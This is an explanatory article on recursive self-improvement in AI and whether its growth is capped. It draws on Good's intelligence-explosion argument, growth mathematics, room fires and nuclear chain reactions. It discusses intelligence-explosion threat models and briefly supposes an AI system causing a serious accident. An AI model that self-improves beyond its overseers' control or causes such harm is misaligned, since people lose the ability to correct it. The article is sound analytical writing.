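# Recursive self-improvement and the analogies used to explain why it is capped

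## What recursive self-improvement is and what it means for it to be capped

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which a system's improvements make it, or its successor, better at producing further improvements. The term comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where it covers systems that do some or all of the research behind the next ones. In the 1950s and 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off a rapid rise in ability far beyond the human level, which he called an "intelligence explosion". RSI can occur without an intelligence explosion, since a system may get better at improving itself and still gain very little in total.

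A common reply to Good is that every process that feeds on itself eventually stops. Fires go out, bombs blow themselves apart, and bacteria fill their dish. Such a process has a cap, a level it cannot grow beyond under given conditions. Its headroom is the distance between its current level and the cap. Saying that recursive self-improvement is capped doesn't specify how high the cap is or how quickly the process reaches it.

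### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture given at IBM in December 1958, Good (1959) supposed that someone would one day build a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, and use it to design a better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow. He also thought that a mechanical brain would not be of much use until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a short time between having no very good machines and having a great many.

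Later writers mostly quote the version of 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put into three sentences an argument that takes a little longer to set out in steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human being could.
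4. Human beings designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one again, and so on, until human intelligence is far behind.

Good did not explain why the machine could outdo itself as well as its makers. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the reason, noting that if a machine can design things that no human designer could, and humans designed the machine, then it can design something beyond itself.

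The argument depends most on the words "and so on". Even if the first machine designs a successor slightly better than itself, the premises don't establish how much better, and the chain continues only if each machine's gain is large enough to produce a further gain in the next. Chalmers named this unstated assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He considered it the most crucial assumption in the argument and thought an opponent would do best to attack it. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might be no better at design. Returns might also shrink, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields a 5% gain in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If gains kept halving in this way, the chain could continue forever, with every machine better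 than its maker, without any machine getting more than about 21% above the starting point.

Hall (2007) argued in *Self-Improving AI* that if people can eventually build an artificial intellect equal to their own, that intellect can build another equal, but this does not mean that either can improve itself without limit.

Chalmers argues that the thesis only has to hold for the number of steps needed to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred, and only among systems of some suitable type. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions still lack support, and that neither Chalmers nor Nick Bostrom, who defended the hypothesis in 2014, overcomes the case for scepticism. This part of the dispute is empirical, because whether one machine's gain carries over to the next depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, and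 that does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

### Seed AI and the question of the self

The argument is older than the term "recursive self-improvement", which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) has a section on "seed AI", his term for a program that can redesign itself and so become far more capable.

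The "self" in self-improvement can be unclear even for a seed AI, which is a single program with access to its own code. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) points out that a program that improves itself over many generations will probably replace most of its source code, and he asks what "self" then refers to. Good (1962) had already raised a practical version of this problem in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

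It is harder to say what counts as RSI when people and companies are in the loop. Yampolskiy distinguishes direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect RSI, in which people or other systems take part. He doubts that human scientists working with steadily better software count as *self*-improvement, because the scientists don't change. Ord uses the term much more broadly, for everything from projects in which people still do almost all the work to projects in which AI does all of it. The critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raises a similar doubt to Yampolskiy's in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each automated loop needs some signal to replace human judgment, and he thinks a present-day model cannot generate signals of the same quality for the different layers of its own architecture.

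Much of this disagreement is about what to count as part of the loop. The loop does not yet close in 2026 if it includes only the model, because people still do part of the work. It does close for a whole company, counting its staff, models and computers, if the company's models make it better at producing models. This wider loop fits the definition of RSI given at the start, but it includes slow steps as well as fast ones. A company whose researchers need a month to judge each result cannot complete the loop in a day, however quickly its models write code.

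### Sustaining, copying and improving

Comparisons between AI and other runaway processes tend to mix the abilities to self-sustain, self-copy and self-improve. A fire sustains itself because burning wood heats the wood beside it until that wood catches too, but the last log burns by the same chemistry as the first. Bacteria copy themselves, but mutations aside, the daughter cells are no better at dividing than the parent was. In recursive self-improvement, the output changes the process that makes the next output, so a later cycle can be quicker or more productive than an earlier one.

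In his IBM lecture, Good defined learning as modifying a procedure in the light of experience so as to improve it. The method for modifying the procedure is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and type II learning improves that method. A chess student who plays better than last year has learned, and if she has also found a better way to study chess, she has done some type II learning.

Yampolskiy applies the same distinction to software. He counts a genetic algorithm as ordinary self-improvement, because it breeds candidate solutions and selects among them with a fixed test, so its results improve while the algorithm itself stays much the same. He also doesn't count it as recursive self-improvement when a system acquires more of the same kind of memory, since the system runs better but doesn't get better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would qualify.

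An AI company can copy a model and improve it at the same time. Running another instance of the model on newly bought chips is copying. Using the model to find a better training method, which produces a model that finds still better methods, is recursive self-improvement (RSI). An analogy with bacteria may describe the growing number of instances well but not the improvement in training methods.

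### The arithmetic of growth

A microphone near its own loudspeaker is about the simplest self-feeding loop. The microphone picks up a sound, the speaker plays it, and the microphone picks up the result. Two numbers describe what happens next. The multiplication factor k is the ratio of one cycle's output to the previous cycle's. The generation time is how long one cycle takes. In Ord's example, the microphone is 30 metres from the speaker, so the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel that distance.

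After n cycles, an initial output of 1 becomes k^n. If k is 0.9, each echo is fainter than the one before, and the original sound and all its echoes add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times the original. If k is 1.1, the output doubles about every seven cycles, or every 0.7 seconds if each cycle takes a tenth of a second. A small increase in k, from just below 1 to just above it, therefore turns a process that dies out into one that grows exponentially. John von Neumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expected a similar threshold for machines that build machines, where synthesis degenerates below a critical size and can become explosive above it. The generation time affects only how fast the output grows or shrinks. With the same k of 1.1 and a generation time of one year, doubling would take more than seven years.

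When k and the generation time both stay constant, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes as long as the last. A process that improves itself need not behave so regularly. The usual way to allow for this is the equation

dA/dt = cA^p

where A is the level of ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, c is a constant and p is the growth exponent. With p = 1 a doubling of A doubles its rate of increase, which gives exponential growth again. With p = 0.5 a doubling of A raises the rate by only about 41%, and A grows roughly as the square of time. With p = 0 the rate never changes and growth follows a straight line.

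Going from 2A to 4A is twice as far as going from A to 2A, and the speed at each matching point is 2^p times as high, so each doubling takes 2/2^p, or 2^(1−p), times as long as the one before. For p = 2 the factor is one half, as in a 1985 thought experiment by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in which computers design faster computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Any p above 1 likewise produces a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and he shows that even in theory a loop made of separate steps reaches it in a finite time only if its generation time shrinks towards zero.

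The value of p also depends on what A measures. Ord illustrates this with chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chalmers concedes that Good's argument also depends on the measure, since it fails on some rescaled measures of intelligence if it succeeds on the ordinary ones.

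None of these equations contains a cap. The standard way to add one is the logistic equation, dA/dt = cA(1 − A/M), in which M is the cap. While A is small compared with M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. A rises fastest when it reaches half of M, then slows as it approaches M. The curve is S-shaped, and its early part looks much like uncapped growth.

### Four ways of stopping

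The logistic equation describes a slowdown without saying what causes it, and the causes differ in what would lift them.

A stock limit is a cap set by a finite quantity that the process uses up, such as the fuel of a fire. When the stock runs out, the process ends rather than leveling off. If the process grows exponentially, doubling the stock allows only about one more doubling, because each doubling uses about as much as all the earlier ones together.

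A flow limit comes from the rate at which a resource such as air, sunlight or new chips arrives. A process that reaches this limit can stay at a plateau for as long as the supply continues. If the supply rate increases, the plateau rises with it, so the process may keep growing as fast as the supply rate does.

In self-disruption, the process destroys the conditions it needs and stops with resources left over. The standard example is a nuclear bomb, in which the energy of the reaction blows the fuel apart and k falls below 1 while much of the fuel is still unused.

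With diminishing returns, each further improvement takes more effort than the one before, even if nothing runs out or breaks. A fire has no close equivalent, because burning one log does not make the next harder to burn, whereas a researcher who has found the easy improvements is left with the hard ones. However, diminishing returns do not always produce a cap. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 2. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink at every step, but their sum eventually passes any level. It takes more than 12,000 steps to pass 10. Growth with p between 0 and 1 is uncapped in the same way. Showing that improvements are getting harder to find therefore does not show that they will stop, which depends on how fast they get harder.

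### One cap, three speeds

Suppose an ability takes 12 months to double for the first time and stops growing abruptly at 64 times its starting level, after six doublings. The table below shows how many months have passed when the ability reaches each level. Only p differs between the columns.

| Level reached | p = 1.5 | p = 1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the start | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 20 | 24 | 29 |
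| 8 times | 26 | 36 | 53 |
| 16 times | 31 | 48 | 87 |
| 32 times | 34 | 60 | 135 |
| 64 times (the cap) | 36 | 72 | 203 |

With p = 1.5, the process reaches its cap in three years, and the last doubling takes about two months. With p = 0.5, it takes almost 17 years, and the last doubling takes more than five and a half years. The two cases differ in most ways that matter in practice, such as how long people would have to respond, but someone who knew only that growth would end at 64 times the start could not tell them apart.

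Raising the cap also affects the processes very differently. If the cap is 4,096 times the starting level instead of 64, growth continues for twelve doublings instead of six. The process with p = 1.5 reaches the new cap less than five months after passing 64, because its doublings have become so short. The exponential process needs another six years, and the process with p = 0.5 needs about 135 more years. For a fast process, a higher cap greatly raises the final level but hardly changes when the process reaches it.

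The abrupt stop is a simplification. On a logistic curve with the same cap, the same start and an underlying doubling time of 12 months, the ability reaches half the cap after about 72 months and comes within 2% of the cap after about another 72. After 36 months, it is 7.2 times its starting level, compared with 8 times under uncapped exponential growth. Machine ability is hard to measure, so measurements could easily miss a gap of that size, which makes the cap hard to detect early on.

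### The argument from bounded processes

Good considered a cap before he published his 1965 argument. In 1962 he allowed that machines might become fantastically useful for retrieving information while most of their work looked uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He called this a "ceiling" and thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. In one of his notes, he suggested that there might be one because a brain with more than a certain number of neurons could be impossible to organise, much as businesses and countries can be too large. His ceiling was near the human level, though, and he used "explosive" to describe speed, meaning development far faster than any science had yet seen. Chalmers, who defends a version of the argument, accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but adds that human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

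Both sides therefore agree that there is a cap somewhere. The argument from fires and bombs is that all known self-feeding processes are bounded, so recursive self-improvement in AI, which would be a self-feeding process, will be bounded too. This comparison counts against Good's view only if it also shows that the cap is low or that the approach to it is slow.

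## Fire: growth limited by fuel and air

Fire is a familiar self-reinforcing process. Engineers routinely calculate how large a fire can get and how long it takes to reach that limit, so fire is a source of real numbers for the argument from bounded processes.

In a wood fire, heat drives vapour out of the wood, and the flames burn this vapour as it mixes with air, rather than the solid wood. Part of the heat from the flames returns to the wood and drives out more vapour. A kilogram of wood gives off about 19.5 megajoules (MJ) when it burns, according to the guide to FASTLite, a 1990s program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for simulating fires in buildings.

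The fire keeps going if enough heat gets back to the fuel to make at least as much vapour as before. A match held against a thick log usually fails to light it, because the log carries the heat away before its surface gets hot enough. In the terms used for the microphone and loudspeaker, the multiplication factor k is below 1. Logs stacked close together heat one another, which can push k above 1. The generation time is the time the next piece of fuel takes to reach its ignition temperature. According to an older NIST report, radiant heat affects how soon a material ignites, how fast it then burns and how quickly flame spreads across its surface, so a larger fire can speed up its own growth.

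### Fire as an image in the AI debate

The comparison between fire and AI doesn't seem to have a single author, and it usually appears as a figure of speech rather than a developed argument. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman lists feedback loops that grew quickly and then leveled off. One example is an invasive species, which "may spread like wildfire… until it covers the entire available territory". The slang word "foom" also suggests something catching fire. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) explains that the word imitates the sound one might imagine an intelligence explosion making.

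Newman also argues more generally that no recursive process in the Earth's history has ever gone completely out of control, since the Earth still exists in its current form. He allows that AI might be the first. His argument is true of fire, but the cap it implies is very high. The planet has survived every fire so far, including some that destroyed whole cities, as well as the nuclear test that some physicists had feared might ignite the atmosphere.

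### Ignition, growth and flashover

A room fire usually begins with one burning object. At this stage the room contains plenty of air, and the fire grows as fast as it can ignite more fuel. Engineers measure its size by the heat release rate Q, the energy it gives off per second, and for a wide range of fires they model the growth as

Q = αt²

where t is the time since the fire began to grow and α is a constant for the type of fire. NIST lists four standard curves, called slow, medium, fast and ultra-fast, which reach 1,055 kilowatts (kW) after 600, 300, 150 and 75 seconds. (The odd number is 1,000 British thermal units per second.) The medium curve suits a mixed collection of household goods with nothing especially flammable among them. Its α is 1,055/300², or about 0.0117 kW/s².

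This growth is slower than exponential. Differentiating Q = αt² gives a growth rate of 2αt. Since t = √(Q/α), that rate is proportional to √Q, so a growing room fire has a growth exponent p of 0.5. The medium fire takes 124 seconds to double from 1,055 kW and another 176 seconds to double again. This may be because new fuel catches light only at the fire's edge. If flame spreads outward at a steady speed across a flat surface, the burning area is a circle that grows with the square of time.

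The square law can break down abruptly. Smoke and hot gas collect under the ceiling and radiate heat down onto everything in the room. NIST's *Fire Dynamics* (updated 2025) defines flashover as the transition in which surfaces exposed to gases hotter than 600 °C reach their ignition temperature at roughly the same time. A fire that had been spreading from one object to the next now burns nearly everything that can burn. The walls and ceiling make this possible by holding in heat, but they also keep out air. The consultancy Hughes Associates notes that an enclosure can reduce a fire's heat release, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on the room's shape and ventilation.

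A formula by the fire scientist Philip Thomas estimates the heat release rate that brings on flashover. In kilowatts, it is

7.8 × (area of the room's inner surfaces) + 378 × A√H

where A is the area of the opening in square metres and H is its height in metres. The first term covers heat lost to the walls, floor and ceiling, and the second covers heat that escapes through the opening. Take a room 4 metres long, 3 metres wide and 2.4 metres high, with one open door 0.8 metres wide and 2 metres high. Its inner surfaces, leaving out the door, come to 56 square metres, and A√H is 1.6 × √2, or about 2.26. The formula gives about 1,300 kW, which a medium fire reaches after about five and a half minutes.

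### The limit set by the door

After flashover the room produces more fuel vapour than the incoming air can burn. Hot gas flows out through the top of the door and fresh air flows in underneath. The inflow is about ½A√H kilograms per second, and each kilogram of air that takes part in burning releases about 3,000 kilojoules, so the greatest heat release rate the opening can support is

Q = 1,500 × A√H

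in kilowatts. NIST credits the underlying idea to the researcher Kunio Kawagoe, whose experiments and many later ones supported it. For the example door the limit is about 3,400 kW, or 3.4 megawatts (MW).

On the medium curve, the fire reaches this limit after 538 seconds, or about nine minutes, when it has burned only about 31 kg of wood. If the room started with 500 kg, the remaining 469 kg would last another 45 minutes at 3.4 MW. In practice, the fire would probably reach the limit sooner, because flashover ignites the rest of the room at once.

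The table below compares how the same 500 kg of wood burns under four supplies of air. The window in the third row is 1.2 metres square, and its top is level with the top of the door. The figures for the sealed room in the first row are based on FASTLite's default assumption that flames go out when oxygen falls to about 10% of the air.

| Air supply | Peak heat release | Time of peak | Wood burned by then | Fire ends |
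|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | 0.7 MW | 4 minutes | 3 kg | at 4 minutes, with 497 kg left |
| Open door | 3.4 MW | 9 minutes | 31 kg | after 54 minutes |
| Open door and broken window | 5.8 MW | 12 minutes | 69 kg | after 36 minutes |
| Unlimited air | 22 MW | 23 minutes | 500 kg | after 23 minutes |

These figures are rough. The curve describes only a fire's growth, and a real fire fades gradually as the wood shrinks instead of burning at full rate to the last kilogram. Some of the vapour also burns outside the door, so the wood in the room would run out earlier than the table shows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such calculations first-order methods in its manual for fire inspectors. It warns that fire dynamics "rarely dictates a single answer" and advises inspectors to work out a range of cases, for example with a door open and with it shut.

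Even so, the differences between the rows are too large to come from such errors. The amount of fuel is the same throughout, yet the peak varies about thirtyfold. An estimate based on the wood alone would give a peak of 22 MW in a room whose door allows 3.4 MW. Air is the flow limit and wood is the stock limit. With only the door open, the flow limit takes effect when the fire has burned about 6% of the wood. Another 500 kg of wood would keep the fire burning at the same peak rate for another 48 minutes.

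Breaking the window, by contrast, immediately raises the cap from 3.4 to 5.8 MW and ends the fire 18 minutes sooner, because the fuel burns faster. A fire may break the window itself, since heat often cracks window glass.

With only the door open, a fire on the standard "slow" growth curve would take about 18 minutes to reach the 3.4 MW cap, and one on the "ultra-fast" curve would take just over two minutes.

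### A fire that seemed to be going out

On the evening of 28 March 1994, a man left his first-floor apartment at 62 Watts Street in Manhattan with a plastic trash bag on top of the gas stove. The pilot light probably ignited the bag, and the fire spread to bottles of liquor on the counter and then to the wooden floor. Recent renovations had sealed the apartment against draughts, and the man had shut all the doors and windows, so the only air came down the chimney of an open fireplace.

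The fire burned for nearly an hour while starved of air. Someone then reported smoke and sparks from the chimney, and the fire department sent hose teams to the first and second floors. When the first-floor team forced the apartment door, air rushed in, warm gas came out, and a large flame followed the gas up the stairway. The three firefighters on the second-floor landing died. A neighbour's video showed the flame lasting at least six and a half minutes, but such backdrafts usually burn out within seconds.

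The fire department asked NIST to work out where so much fuel had come from. In the simulation, the fire grew to nearly 1 MW in about five minutes, then shrank rapidly as oxygen fell below 10%, and the apartment cooled from about 300 °C to below 100 °C. But heat kept driving vapour out of the fuel, and the vapour collected in the apartment because there was too little air to burn it. When the simulated door opened at 2,250 seconds, the fire grew to more than 5 MW within a few seconds and the stairway heated to over 1,200 °C. The stored vapour kept the flame going for more than seven minutes.

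The simulation is a reconstruction, but it matches the flows the surviving team reported, the length of the video and the melted glass in the skylight. The case shows that a stall caused by a flow limit can be misleading. Before the door opened, the temperature in the apartment would have suggested a dying fire. But the unburned fuel was still there, and some of it was already vapour, so the fire did not have to repeat its slow early growth once air arrived. People raised the cap unintentionally by opening the door to fight the fire.

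A similar jump in AI would require one useful input to build up while a shortage of another held progress back. For example, researchers could accumulate promising ideas faster than their computers could test them, and a large delivery of chips would then produce a burst of results. The fire analogy can't be used to estimate how likely this is, but it does show that slow progress under a flow limit is weak evidence that the process is near its final level.

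### Damage below the cap

In the example room, flashover happens when the fire is giving off less than 40% of the heat that the door allows and has burned about 7 kg of wood, or 1.5% of the total. NIST puts the heat reaching the floor at that moment at about 20 kW per square metre, compared with 1 on a sunny day. Exposure to 3 to 5 kW per square metre causes skin pain within seconds. Anyone still in the room would be very unlikely to survive, even though the fire is still well below its cap.

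Fire therefore supports the claim that self-feeding processes stop, but not the conclusion people often draw from it, that they are safe. Safety depends on whether the cap is below the level at which serious harm begins. In the sealed room, the fire goes out before most of the furniture catches light, but with the door open, the cap is more than twice the level needed for flashover. Both fires are bounded, and only the calculation for each room shows which is dangerous. An argument that AI is bounded similarly needs estimates of both the cap and the level of ability that would be harmful.

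### What a fire cannot do

A fire sustains itself without getting any better at burning, so the last kilogram of wood needs as much air as the first. This flaw in the comparison with recursive self-improvement matters more than any of the numbers.

The cap in the door formula stays fixed because the heat released per kilogram of air, 3,000 kilojoules, is set by chemistry, and burning doesn't change it. If a fire could get twice the heat from each kilogram of air, the same door would allow 6.8 MW instead of 3.4. Recursive self-improvement in AI can, by definition, change figures of this kind. Chips limit how much computing a company can do, much as the door limits the air, but better algorithms can get more from each chip. The process can therefore raise its own cap, though it doesn't remove it and the gains might run out quickly. A fire can raise its cap only by damaging the building.

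A fire also cannot look for fuel or economise on it. It heats whatever is nearby and burns as fast as the air allows, even if burning more slowly would make it last longer. A company that runs short of chips can order more, save the ones it has for the most valuable work, or pay researchers to find methods that need fewer. People already do all of this, so the difference holds even if AI systems cannot do it themselves.

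Newman's case rests mainly on diminishing returns, so it does not depend on fire either. His wildfire image fits the spread of a model to more chips, or of a product to more users, better than it fits improvements to the model. A wildfire ends when it has burned all the land it can reach, but a company that has put its model on every available chip can still replace it with a better one.

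## Nuclear chain reactions: growth that stops with most of the fuel unused

In a nuclear chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases particles that can split others. Both sides of the debate about recursive self-improvement use it as an analogy. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much changes when a self-feeding process crosses a threshold. Sceptics in online debates prefer the bomb, which blasts itself apart almost as soon as the reaction starts.

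### Neutrons and the multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus usually splits into two smaller ones, a process called fission. This releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Each new neutron may split another nucleus, escape from the uranium, or be absorbed by a nucleus that doesn't split. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation is called k.

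The physicist Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first reactor. In *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), a wartime report later declassified, he assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission. At that figure, k equals 1 when about 45% of the neutrons cause another fission.

A larger pile of uranium has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. This raises k, but only up to a limit set by the materials. Fermi estimated that an infinitely large pile of the materials he used would have a k of about 1.054.

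### Chicago Pile-1

Fermi's team built the reactor, Chicago Pile-1, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago in late 1942. It contained about 330 tonnes of graphite and 46 tonnes of uranium metal and uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium-235. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept k below 1 until the team was ready.

A pile with k below 1 still multiplies the few neutrons that uranium gives off by itself. As with the microphone and loudspeaker, the total is 1/(1 − k) times the input, which is 100 times at a k of 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Every night during construction, the team left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. The reading rose from 42 counts per minute at 15 layers to 470 at 36 and 12,400 at 54.

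From the readings and the size of the pile, Fermi calculated a ratio that would fall to zero when k reached 1. The ratio was 390 at 15 layers, 70 at 45 and 9.5 at 54, so the team knew before reaching the threshold that it would be at about the 56th layer.

On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, Fermi had the last cadmium rod pulled out in steps. The neutron count rose after each step and then leveled off. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

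At that value, the neutron count doubles in ln 2/ln 1.0006, or about 1,155, generations. The average generation lasted about 0.1 seconds, so each doubling took roughly two minutes. Yudkowsky gives the same figure and says the pile ran for 28 minutes, which would be 14 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 16,000.

Fermi himself reported slightly faster growth, with a doubling about every minute and a "relaxation time" of about two minutes. This is normally the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of 2.72, so two minutes implies a doubling every 83 seconds. Later accounts may have mistaken the relaxation time for the doubling time. The difference becomes large over 28 minutes, when doubling every 83 seconds would give growth by a factor of more than a million.

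The pile had reached only about half a watt when the automatic safety rods dropped in and stopped it. Ten days later the team ran it at about 200 watts, and went no higher to keep radiation outside the building well below the level they considered tolerable. In both cases people set the limit, with nearly all of the uranium still unused.

### Prompt and delayed neutrons

Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at the moment a nucleus splits. The other 0.6% or so are delayed neutrons, which the fragments emit about 13 seconds later on average. Delayed neutrons account for nearly all of the average generation time, since 0.6% of 13 seconds is about 0.08 seconds.

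The pile's k was 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone. A chain of prompt neutrons started by one neutron would have totalled about 185 neutrons before dying out. The reaction grew only because delayed neutrons kept starting new chains, so their delay slowed its growth. Fermi wrote that this made the pile rather easy to control. With one of the control strips a centimetre from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours.

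If k had been 1.0006 on prompt neutrons alone, the neutron count would still have needed 1,155 generations to double. Yudkowsky says this would have taken only a tenth of a second, which implies a generation time of about 0.0001 seconds. A generation in a graphite pile probably takes closer to 0.001 seconds, so doubling would take about a second. The table uses this slower figure and includes a bomb for comparison.

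| Case | k | Generation time | Time to double | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 as run | 1.0006 | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Same k on prompt neutrons alone | 1.0006 | 0.001 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Bomb | 2 | 10 nanoseconds | 10 nanoseconds | 100 nanoseconds |

The first two rows have the same k, so the hundredfold difference in speed comes entirely from the generation time. The pile was close to the second row, because raising k by a little over half a percent would have let prompt neutrons sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. The pile would then have melted or caught fire rather than exploded like a bomb, because its materials couldn't bring k anywhere near 2.

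### What Yudkowsky takes from the pile

Yudkowsky first used the example in a 2008 exchange with the economist Robin Hanson, which appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. A pile with k at 0.9994 and a pile with k at 1.0006 are almost identical, but the reaction settles down in the first and keeps growing in the second. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

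He called the analogy inexact. A pile repeats the same event, whereas a program can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. He thought it might still be possible to ask how many further improvements each one leads to on average.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he uses k mainly to classify the possible outcomes for AI. If k is below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the one before, and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. He compares an intelligence explosion to a prompt k well above 1, meaning that an AI can improve itself by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

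The distinction between prompt and delayed neutrons is probably the most useful part of the comparison. An AI company's loop also has fast steps, such as writing and testing code, and slow ones, such as building data centres. If the fast steps alone give a k below 1, the loop can still grow, but only as quickly as the slow steps allow. A modest improvement in the fast steps could then make growth much faster, as it would have in the pile. Whether AI research is near either threshold has to be measured.

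The pile is weaker evidence that such a threshold would come as a surprise. The foil readings rose about 300-fold before k reached 1, and Fermi used them to predict correctly which layer would bring it there. But he could do this only because he knew from theory what to calculate. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone understands thinking well enough to make a similar prediction about AI.

### How a bomb stops itself

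In a bomb, prompt neutrons alone must give a k far above 1. Yudkowsky gives 2.3 as a typical order of magnitude, but 2 makes the arithmetic easier. If k is 2 and each generation takes about 10 nanoseconds, a single neutron leads to about 2 × 10²⁴ fissions after some 80 generations, or 0.8 microseconds. Roughly 0.9 kg of uranium contains that many nuclei.

When k is 2, about 99.9% of the energy comes from the last ten generations. The core therefore stays almost still for most of the reaction, then rapidly heats up and expands. If its radius grows by 10%, its density falls by 25%, and a neutron travelling straight out from the centre passes about 17% fewer nuclei. More neutrons escape without hitting anything, so k falls. Once k drops below 1, the reaction dies away while the uranium is still flying apart.

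The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima contained about 64 kg of uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Complete fission of one kilogram releases as much energy as about 17,500 tons, so a little under 0.9 kg split. The usual figure is 1.4% of the uranium, though the uncertainty in the size of the explosion allows anything from about 1.1% to 1.6%. The rest did not split because the energy released blew the uranium apart and stopped the chain reaction, an effect called self-disruption. An estimate based on the amount of fuel would have put the energy about 70 times too high.

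As sceptics say, the reaction stopped itself early, with 1.4% of the uranium used. But going from 1.4% to 100% takes only about six doublings, so another 60 nanoseconds at the same rate would have used up the rest. Even so, the explosion destroyed most of Hiroshima and killed tens of thousands of people.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* makes a similar point in a dialogue on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One character argues that stacking more uranium must be safe because every such process eventually hits a limit. The other replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too, but a bullet can still pierce skin. The dialogue doesn't address the more careful claim that the limit for AI is low.

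When a bomb blows itself apart also depends on its design. The Nagasaki bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze its plutonium core, so the core had further to expand before k fell below 1. Roughly a sixth of the plutonium split, more than ten times the share of fuel that split in the Hiroshima bomb.

For AI, self-disruption would mean progress destroying something it depends on. For example, an AI system might cause an accident so serious that governments shut down the data centres. Improvement would stop, but only after the harm was done, and the shutdown would be little evidence of how much further the technology could have gone.

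### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Its heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and make nearby nuclei fuse too.

Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that such a chain reaction was very unlikely. In 1946, the year after the first bombs exploded, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case in a classified report. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the three compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose energy, because the reaction can spread only if the heating is faster. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which emit it as X-rays, and most of these escape because air is transparent to them.

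Where the physics was uncertain, the three made assumptions that favoured ignition. They supposed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the value for one of the most energetic outcomes, and that nuclei fused about as readily as their physical size allowed. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell as the temperature rose, and Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* gives the lowest value in the report as about 1.6. The gains therefore never exceeded about 63% of the losses, which is similar to a k below 1.

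The small factor of 1.6 applies at about 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* adds that a bomb big enough to pose a risk would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would increase the safety margin. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion directly and found it less likely than the report had assumed.

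The margin is far larger for ordinary hydrogen. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished after his death, Bethe (2020) calculated that hydrogen at 20 million degrees burns at least 10¹⁷ times too slowly to explode.

Accounts differ on how far the report settled the matter. In an interview quoted in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Konopinski's work put the question "really at rest". Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear lasted throughout the testing programme, as bombs became up to a thousand times more powerful. The report recommended further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

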